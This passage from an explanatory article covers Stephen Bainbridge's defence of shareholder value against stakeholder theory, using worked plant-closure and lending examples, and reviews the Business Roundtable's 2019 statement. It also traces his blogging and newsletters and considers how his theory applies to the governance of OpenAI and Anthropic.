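Lipton thinks this answer misses the best version of the objection, which is that "law" means what courts will actually enforce. A closer reading of the opinions cannot refute that, because the disagreement is about what counts as law. She also finds Bainbridge inconsistent about the 30 or so states with constituency statutes, which let directors consider groups other than shareholders. Under Pennsylvania's, directors need not treat any group's interests as dominant. Bainbridge maintains that even these statutes do not let directors favor other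 groups over shareholders, although their wording suggests otherwise and he read them differently when they were new.

The business judgment rule therefore doesn't refute Bainbridge's claim that Delaware directors have a legal duty to pursue shareholder value, but it limits the duty's practical effect. The duty gives conscientious directors a goal and prevents a board from announcing, as Ford did, that shareholders come last. It cannot force a board that keeps quiet about such motives to choose the more profitable option.

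### Closing a plant

Bainbridge often tests the two theories by applying them to a decision to close an obsolete plant, as he did in an op-ed for the *New York Times*. Suppose Maria's bakery, now a listed chain, has an old plant with 200 workers. Moving production to a newer plant in another town would cost a one-time $10 million and save $3 million a year for ten years. At a discount rate of 8 percent, those savings are worth about $20 million today, so closing the plant would make the shareholders about $10 million better off. The newer plant would hire 120 people.

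The interests may coincide. If the closure would also cost the chain $2 million a year in lost local sales and departing staff, the net saving would be worth less than $7 million, and the board should keep the plant open for the shareholders' sake. Without that added cost, some group must lose, and under Bainbridge's rule the board should close the plant. Stakeholder theory requires the board to weigh 200 lost jobs against 120 new ones, one town's taxes against another's, and all of these against $10 million for investors, but doesn't specify how much each should count.

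Bainbridge worries most about what a dishonest director could do with that freedom. He writes in the op-ed that "managers who are responsible for everyone are responsible to no one." Suppose the chief executive wants to keep the old plant because he lives nearby and enjoys being the town's largest employer. He can say he is protecting the workers. If he later wants to close it, he can point to the 120 new jobs.

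Robert Miller, who praised the book when it came out, has since taken the argument further. In Legal Theory Blog's *Miller on Shareholders and Stakeholders in Corporate Law* (2026), he calls stakeholder theory "essentially vacuous" because it does not explain which interests count or how to trade them off. He says its leading advocates admit that it needs a further moral theory, which might be anything from utilitarianism to natural law.

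The argument proves less than Miller suggests. A standard without a formula can still rule out some decisions, such as ruining a town to save $10,000. Trustees must be fair to present and future beneficiaries whose interests conflict, and courts manage to supervise them. Shareholder value is also less exact than it looks, since the $3 million saving is the directors' own forecast. A chief executive who wants to keep the plant could raise his estimate of the lost sales, and the business judgment rule would usually protect him. Still, investors can compare a company's profits and share price with those of its competitors, and they have no such simple way to measure its overall effect on society.

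Many of Bainbridge's opponents would give employees seats on the board, so that the groups could bargain with each other instead of relying on a formula. Bainbridge answers that such boards monitor managers less well and spend their time fighting over resources, and he cites studies that found little benefit from Germany's system of employee directors. Lipton notes that Jens Dammann and Horst Eidenmüller, whom Bainbridge cites on the harm such conflict does, later concluded that it could be worthwhile because a divided board finds it harder to turn a company's wealth into political power.

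### Harms that fall on others

Bainbridge also argues that maximizing shareholder value tends to benefit everyone with a stake in the company. Lenders and employees have fixed claims, while shareholders get whatever remains, so shareholders want the total to be as large as possible. But an example from his own introduction shows how this can fail. A company borrows $2,000 and can choose between two investments. The safer one returns $3,000 with a probability of 10 percent, $2,000 with 80 percent and $1,000 with 10 percent. The riskier one returns $5,000 with a probability of 20 percent, $2,000 with 60 percent and nothing with 20 percent. Because of limited liability, the bank bears any shortfall. Ignoring interest, the expected results are:

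| | Safer investment | Riskier investment |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | $1,900 | $1,600 |
| Shareholders | $100 | $600 |
| Total | $2,000 | $2,200 |

The riskier investment creates more value here, although the bank is worse off. But if that investment's best outcome were $3,500, the total would fall to $1,900. The shareholders would still prefer it because they would expect $300 instead of $100, even though it would destroy value.

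A bank that lends to a company can protect itself by charging more interest or restricting how the company uses the money, but people who live near a factory usually have no contract with it. Bainbridge spent part of his childhood near the Nashua River in Massachusetts, where paper and textile mills dumped their waste, and in the book he uses the river to illustrate the harm companies can do to their neighbors. He would leave such harms to general laws on pollution, labor and consumer protection, which apply to every company and make harmful conduct expensive. Elected legislators would decide how much pollution to allow. He thinks asking executives to make such choices undermines democracy, because nobody elected them to set social policy.

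Stakeholder theory is strongest when those laws fail. Companies often know more about their products than regulators do, and they lobby against rules that would cost them money. In the plant example, suppose the 200 workers and their town lose $15 million in wages and property values that no law makes the company pay. The shareholders gain $10 million, so unless the other town gains at least $5 million, the closure makes society poorer, yet Bainbridge's rule still requires it. The river is also an awkward example for him. An 1877 state report described it as polluted along its whole length, and it still stank when he was a boy some eighty years later. Clean-water laws eventually helped restore it, which supports his view that legislation works, but this took several generations.

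Bainbridge would answer that directors who are allowed to consider social harms will not necessarily reduce them. The mills' owners, for example, knew what was in the water. He expects stakeholder capitalism to produce more public relations than change, and a mill that cleaned up alone would be at a competitive disadvantage.

Even a good legislature could not solve every problem. In Legal Theory Blog's *Kovvali on Government Failure and Corporate Reform* (2026), Aneil Kovvali observes that government cannot interfere or offer an adequate remedy in some areas, such as speech and personal dignity. But he warns that a refusal to regulate may simply reflect what divided voters want, which supports Bainbridge's argument about democracy.

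Moon questions a different part of Bainbridge's argument. Bainbridge accepts that companies must obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable, so shareholder value is not quite the only goal. But how far companies obey depends on whether directors face serious consequences for ignoring their employees' lawbreaking. Bainbridge has opposed a broad reading of directors' duty to watch for lawbreaking because he thinks such a reading would erode the business judgment rule. His opposition weakens his answer on regulation, which depends on companies following the rules.

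### The Business Roundtable's statement

Bainbridge wrote the book largely in response to the Business Roundtable, the association of chief executives whose lobbying he had supported as a young lawyer. In 1997 the Roundtable said that directors' paramount duty was to stockholders and that balancing stockholders' interests against those of other groups was unworkable. In August 2019 it reversed itself and committed its members to customers, employees, suppliers, communities and shareholders, in that order.

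Bainbridge had already examined the change in *Making Sense of The Business Roundtable's Reversal on Corporate Purpose* (2020). In the book he considers whether the executives had adopted progressive politics, were responding to customers and investors, hoped to head off regulation, or missed the days when shareholders left them alone. He concludes that the statement was mostly greenwashing, meaning a show of social concern without a change in conduct. Executives had little reason to sacrifice profits, because their pay and job prospects still depended heavily on them.

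Later events mostly support him. Six days after the 2019 statement, the Roundtable explained that companies must consider other groups to succeed and return value to shareholders, which is close to Bainbridge's position. *An assessment of the business roundtable's corporation purpose redefinition* found very limited evidence that other stakeholders of the members' companies became better off in the following years, while executives' pay rose significantly. In July 2025, Bainbridge compared the Roundtable's current position with the 2019 statement, and Pileggi (2025) called the earlier one "just PR" in *Prior Business Roundtable Statement on Social Justice*.

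Lipton asks why stakeholder talk should bother Bainbridge. If such talk pleases customers and keeps regulators away, it increases shareholder value, and Bainbridge describes Ford's generosity in much the same way. One possible answer is that the same talk gives managers an excuse when profits fall. But Bainbridge also insists that executives will not really abandon profit, which gives him less reason to fear stakeholder talk. Lipshaw (2020), in *The False Dichotomy of Corporate Governance Platitudes*, doubts that the shareholder and stakeholder camps offer a real choice, since managers routinely balance the interests of different groups.

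### Benefit without control

Bainbridge wants companies to serve their shareholders but opposes giving shareholders more power. These positions are compatible, since a trust can likewise exist for the benefit of a child who has no say in how the trustee invests the money. Bainbridge thinks shareholders would agree to a similar arrangement, in which directors have a fixed goal and wide freedom in pursuing it.

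Courts supervise trustees fairly strictly but leave most decisions by directors alone, so much of the pressure to pursue shareholder value has to come from shareholders. Bainbridge relies on this pressure in the book, where he describes hedge fund activists as enforcing the bargain between companies and investors. His example is Etsy, an online marketplace known for its social commitments until activists intervened. Yet he had spent years arguing against greater shareholder power, and Lipton thinks the rise of such activists is awkward for that position. He can reply that the funds used powers shareholders already had, but if those powers were as weak as he would like, boards could more easily stray from shareholder value.

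Shareholders with more power might not want what Bainbridge assumes they want. Lipton's main criticism is that he treats stakeholder capitalism as a movement to free managers, when much of it now comes from investors. Some investors would accept lower returns for cleaner air. Others own shares in thousands of companies and could gain financially if an oil producer earned less but did less damage to the rest of their holdings. Under Bainbridge's rule, directors must maximize the value of each company separately, even if most of its shareholders would prefer something else.

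Hayden and Bodie argue in *The Problem of Purpose in Corporate Law* that a corporate purpose means little without the governing power to carry it out. Bainbridge partly agrees, since he cites shareholders' exclusive right to elect directors as evidence that the law puts them first. He wants shareholders to keep that right but not to use it to direct the business.

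## His blog and his comments on AI companies

Bainbridge has also argued for director primacy and shareholder value outside the law reviews, in newspaper columns and in more than twenty years of blogging. The exact start date of his blog, ProfessorBainbridge.com, is unclear, but it was running by April 2005, when the Delaware lawyer Francis Pileggi thanked him in *Thank you Professor Bainbridge* (2005) for a link.

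Bainbridge's blog covered politics, Catholicism and wine as well as corporate law. *World affairs* (2005), a June post on Pileggi's blog, recommended one of his posts on a subject other than corporate law, while acknowledging that the subject was outside the scope of Pileggi's blog. The *ABA Journal*, the magazine of the American Bar Association, named ProfessorBainbridge.com one of the top 100 law blogs every year from 2007 to 2012 except 2009.

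His columns had a similar mix. The bibliography on his UCLA School of Law page lists about 90 columns from January 2004 to March 2007 for TCS Daily, an online opinion magazine called Tech Central Station until mid-2005. In six weeks in the spring of 2005, he wrote about the burden of Sarbanes-Oxley on small businesses, the election of Pope Benedict XVI, wine, and his support for a Senate deal over the filibuster. He also wrote 14 columns for the *Washington Examiner* in 2006 and 2007. These were more political, and he sometimes criticized his own side in them. Three weeks before the 2006 midterm elections, he published one headlined "Bush 43 Has Been a Disaster for Conservatives."

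### Scholarship on the blog

Bainbridge often used these outlets to bring his academic arguments to other readers. In November 2006 he was a guest writer at the political blog Outside the Beltway, where his posts included "Why a Board?", which shares its title with his 2002 article on group decisions. TCS Daily ran his column "Why Have a Board of Directors?" the same month. The *Harvard Law Review* had published his exchange with Bebchuk earlier that year, and by June 2007 the *Daily Deal* was describing it as "an intellectual battle" and calling Bainbridge "The Contrarian."

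In May 2009, according to *Corporate governance commentary* (2009), he wrote online about director primacy, shareholder rights, takeover defenses and whether the stock market is efficient, quoting Henry Manne and linking to law review articles, including his own. His posts on *Dodge v. Ford* came fourteen years before the article on the case.

Bainbridge was sometimes blunter on his blog than in his scholarship. In one post he wrote that the social obligation of business was to "sustainably maximize long-term profits for shareholders. Nothing more. Nothing less." He states the rule more carefully in his 2023 book.

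### The move to Substack

Bainbridge announced that he would give up general punditry on his blog and concentrate on business law and economics, according to *Bainbridge Rebrands*, an undated note from the International Center for Law & Economics.

He has since separated the subjects into two newsletters. His UCLA page calls ProfessorBainbridge.com his "former blog" and sends readers to BainbridgeOnCorporations.com, a newsletter on the publishing platform Substack. His retrospective on 2025, listed in Reletter's *Bainbridge on Corporations*, calls it "My first year on Substack," so he probably moved around the start of that year. Everything else goes to the second newsletter, StephenBainbridge.com, which Reletter's *StephenBainbridge.com* describes as a journal of Catholicism, politics, culture, food and wine. Its posts include a recipe for shakshuka on savory waffles and a series on the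 science fiction writer John Scalzi.

In his corporate newsletter, Bainbridge writes about the same disputes as in his articles. Around the end of 2025 he returned to whether the rule in *Corwin v. KKR* (2015) still applied after Senate Bill 21, Delaware's 2025 law on deals involving controlling shareholders. Under *Corwin*, if informed and disinterested shareholders freely approve a merger, the directors regain the protection of the business judgment rule, as long as no controlling shareholder has a conflict in the deal. Senate Bill 21 added its own conditions for shareholder approval to the statute, so it was unclear how much the older rule still mattered. Bainbridge examined the question in the context of management buyouts, in which executives buy the company they run.

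A newsletter suits this subject because the law and the market now change faster than law reviews publish. In his 2025 article *DExit Drivers*, Bainbridge concluded that companies' recent departures from Delaware posed little serious threat to the state's dominance. Benjamin Edwards and Carliss Chatman agree with much of his analysis but think later events have weakened it. According to the abstract of their reply in Legal Theory Blog's *Edwards & Chatman on DExit for Dollars* (2026), the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has left Delaware and urged others to follow, and the state's share of companies going public appears to have fallen.

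### AI companies

No comment by Bainbridge has been found on OpenAI, Anthropic or any other AI company. He has not been found to discuss the firing and return of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, Anthropic's governance, or Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI, which a jury decided against Musk on May 18, 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. Bainbridge has written about Musk, but in connection with Tesla. No title in his UCLA bibliography, which runs into 2026, mentions AI. He may still have discussed these events, since he posts often and reserves some posts for paying subscribers.

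Another scholar, Li, has proposed letting AI agents serve as independent directors, always as a minority of the board, according to Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship. Her proposal builds on earlier work by Bainbridge and Henderson.

The OpenAI case raises the question of who should have the final say in a company. In 2023 a nonprofit's board controlled the business and could dismiss its CEO, Sam Altman, without the permission of investors such as Microsoft, as Confino (2023) explained in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*. The board fired him, and he was back within days. A law firm's review later concluded that the directors had not realized the firing would destabilize the company and had not let Altman address their concerns, according to Gerut (2024) in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*. In October 2025 OpenAI's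 business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The foundation's board and the corporation's board have almost all the same members, as *OpenAI Report Card*, which is critical of the company, points out.

Judging by his published theory rather than anything he has said about OpenAI, Bainbridge would probably accept that the board had the authority to fire Altman. Director primacy gives that decision to the directors even if it turns out badly, although the review's findings leave room to question how well they had informed themselves. His rule of shareholder value would not have set their goal, because it concerns business corporations and they were running a nonprofit with a charitable purpose. His case for boards also fits a nonprofit poorly, because it starts from the needs of scattered shareholders, which a nonprofit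 does not have. Anthropic has shareholders, but an independent trust, not its ordinary investors, elects most of its directors, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports. Bainbridge's argument that the law puts shareholders first because they alone elect the board is therefore weaker there.
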